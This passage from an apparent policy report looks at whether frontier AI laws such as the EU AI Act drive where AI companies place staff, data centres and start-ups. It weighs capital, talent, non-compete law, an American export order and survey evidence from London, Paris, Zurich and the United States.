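| Researcher from India | Needs a visa | Needs a visa | Needs a permit, within a yearly quota |

Mistral's three founders, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, started the company in Paris, in their home country of France, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They lobbied to weaken the Act but stayed after it passed. Their decision doesn't prove that the Act did no harm, because nobody can count the companies that founders decided not to start in Paris.

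A company may open an office in a city to hire a few particular researchers. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's team there, and Meta hired all three about six months later. Rival companies came to Zurich to recruit because Google had been there for 20 years and ETH was training more researchers. Swiss AI law played no part in either company's decision.

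The most sought-after researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, so the cost of complying with a local rule may be small compared with their pay. Suppose a rule on internal models cost an office of 100 researchers $2 million a year, or $20,000 each. If their average pay were $1 million, the rule would add 2 per cent to the cost of employing them. Few companies would leave a city with many of the people they want to hire to save that much. A rule that stopped researchers from using the newest models would be much worse for companies, because it would make the office less useful whatever the researchers were paid.

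The AI Act could conceivably have a mild effect of this kind in Paris, but mainly for models a company never intends to sell, and only if the broad reading of its rules on internal use is right.

American law is a bigger threat to all three cities. While the export order of June 2026 applied, Anthropic's British staff in London could not lawfully have worked on its two newest models without an American licence. If a similar order lasted a year, American developers might move frontier research back to the United States and staff it with American citizens, and British and Swiss AI law could not stop them.

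Older laws, such as those on non-compete agreements, may affect where AI companies locate more than AI law does. California's courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, while English courts will enforce reasonable ones. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one developer and immediately join or found another, but one in London may have to wait for months. This probably helps explain why so many AI companies have started in the Bay Area. A British government that wanted more of them could change employment law without changing its frontier safety rules.

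AISI's presence is a plausible advantage for London. Researchers can move between the institute and the developers, and AISI has hired several senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But cause and effect are hard to separate. The government could staff AISI quickly partly because DeepMind had already drawn researchers to London, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices there in the same year the government set up its taskforce.

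Physical closeness does not guarantee cooperation, either. Anthropic has a London office but declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch.

### Surveys, capital and a company in Delaware

Start-ups complain about regulation on both sides of the Atlantic. The App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, surveyed small technology companies in 2025. Nearly 60 per cent of those in Europe said regulation had delayed a product, compared with 44 per cent in the United States (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60 per cent had not.

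The gap of 16 percentage points is smaller than the headline suggests, because American companies also reported many delays, even without a federal AI law. The survey relied on self-reports, and the association lobbies for lighter rules. It asked about delays, so it cannot show whether any company moved abroad. Most small companies build on other people's models and have few or no duties under the AI Act's frontier rules. Data handling was one of the main reasons they gave for changing their products, which points to the GDPR at least as much as to the AI Act.

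Lack of capital looks like a bigger problem. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report in *AI power play* that American investors put $60 billion to $70 billion of venture capital into AI each year, compared with $7 billion to $8 billion in the EU. European AI start-ups raise about $8.5 million in their first funding round, while American ones raise about $13 million. Clark Parsons, who leads the European Startup Network, told them that finance was the main obstacle, though he also wants the EU to stop thinking about how to regulate.

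Parsons's favourite example is Lovable, a fast-growing AI company with a Swedish founder and a Swedish team in Stockholm. It is registered in Delaware because that makes American investors easier to reach. Anyone counting AI companies by legal address would record a loss for Sweden, even though the jobs and research stayed in Stockholm. Registering in Delaware also would not exempt the company from the AI Act when it serves European customers.

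Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that the EU has about 30 per cent more AI professionals per person than the United States. Yet three-quarters of Europeans who do an AI doctorate at an American university stay in the United States for at least five years. Batista Cabanas and Heinz attribute this to better funding, better career paths and softer regulation. The figures don't measure how much each reason matters, because a graduate who takes a job at OpenAI gets the salary, colleagues, computing power and lighter federal law together.

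Regulation can also reduce investment. If investors think the AI Act will make European start-ups less profitable, they will invest less, and founders will then leave for lack of money. In a survey, this would appear as a problem with finance rather than regulation. The studies of the GDPR similarly found fewer investment deals in the EU after the law took effect. But American investors had far more money than European ones long before either law existed.

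### Lighter rules or an earlier start

People who think lighter rules attract AI companies are mostly talking about new data centres and start-ups, while those who think people and capital determined years ago where companies are based are mostly talking about existing ones. Both can be right, because a frontier developer with thousands of staff in San Francisco is very unlikely to move to Zurich for its laws, but a founder who has not yet signed a lease can still choose where to set up.

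DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their cities before those cities had any frontier AI law, and they have stayed, which suggests that such laws have had little influence on where existing developers are based. Research on factories has similarly found that strict environmental rules move some production abroad, but usually not much. However, chemical plants are expensive to move, while an AI company can move a training run by renting computers elsewhere. The factory research may therefore understate how easily strict licensing rules for training could send that work abroad.

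Comparing the United States with Europe cannot settle how much law affects where companies train models and do safety research, because the two differ in too many other ways. The United States has lighter federal AI law, but it also has most of the capital, the largest cloud companies and cheaper electricity than Britain. If it had passed its own AI Act in 2024, it would probably still have most of the world's AI chips today.

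Comparisons between American states are more informative, because federal law and access to capital are much the same in all of them. California has one of the strictest frontier AI laws in the country and is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, while the largest data centres are in states such as Texas, Tennessee and Indiana. Cheap land and faster access to power explain this split between researchers and computers much better than lighter rules do, because California's law still applies to OpenAI when it trains in Texas.

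A territorial safety rule on large training runs would provide a cleaner test, especially if one state or country introduced it and its neighbours did not. Researchers could compare the data centres that companies planned before the rule with those they built afterwards, and check whether companies built the missing ones in a neighbouring jurisdiction instead. Australia plans to make standards for large data centres law in 2027, which would provide a partial test. Those standards cover electricity and water, so they would show how companies respond to the cost of a territorial rule, but not to a duty to prove that a model is safe.
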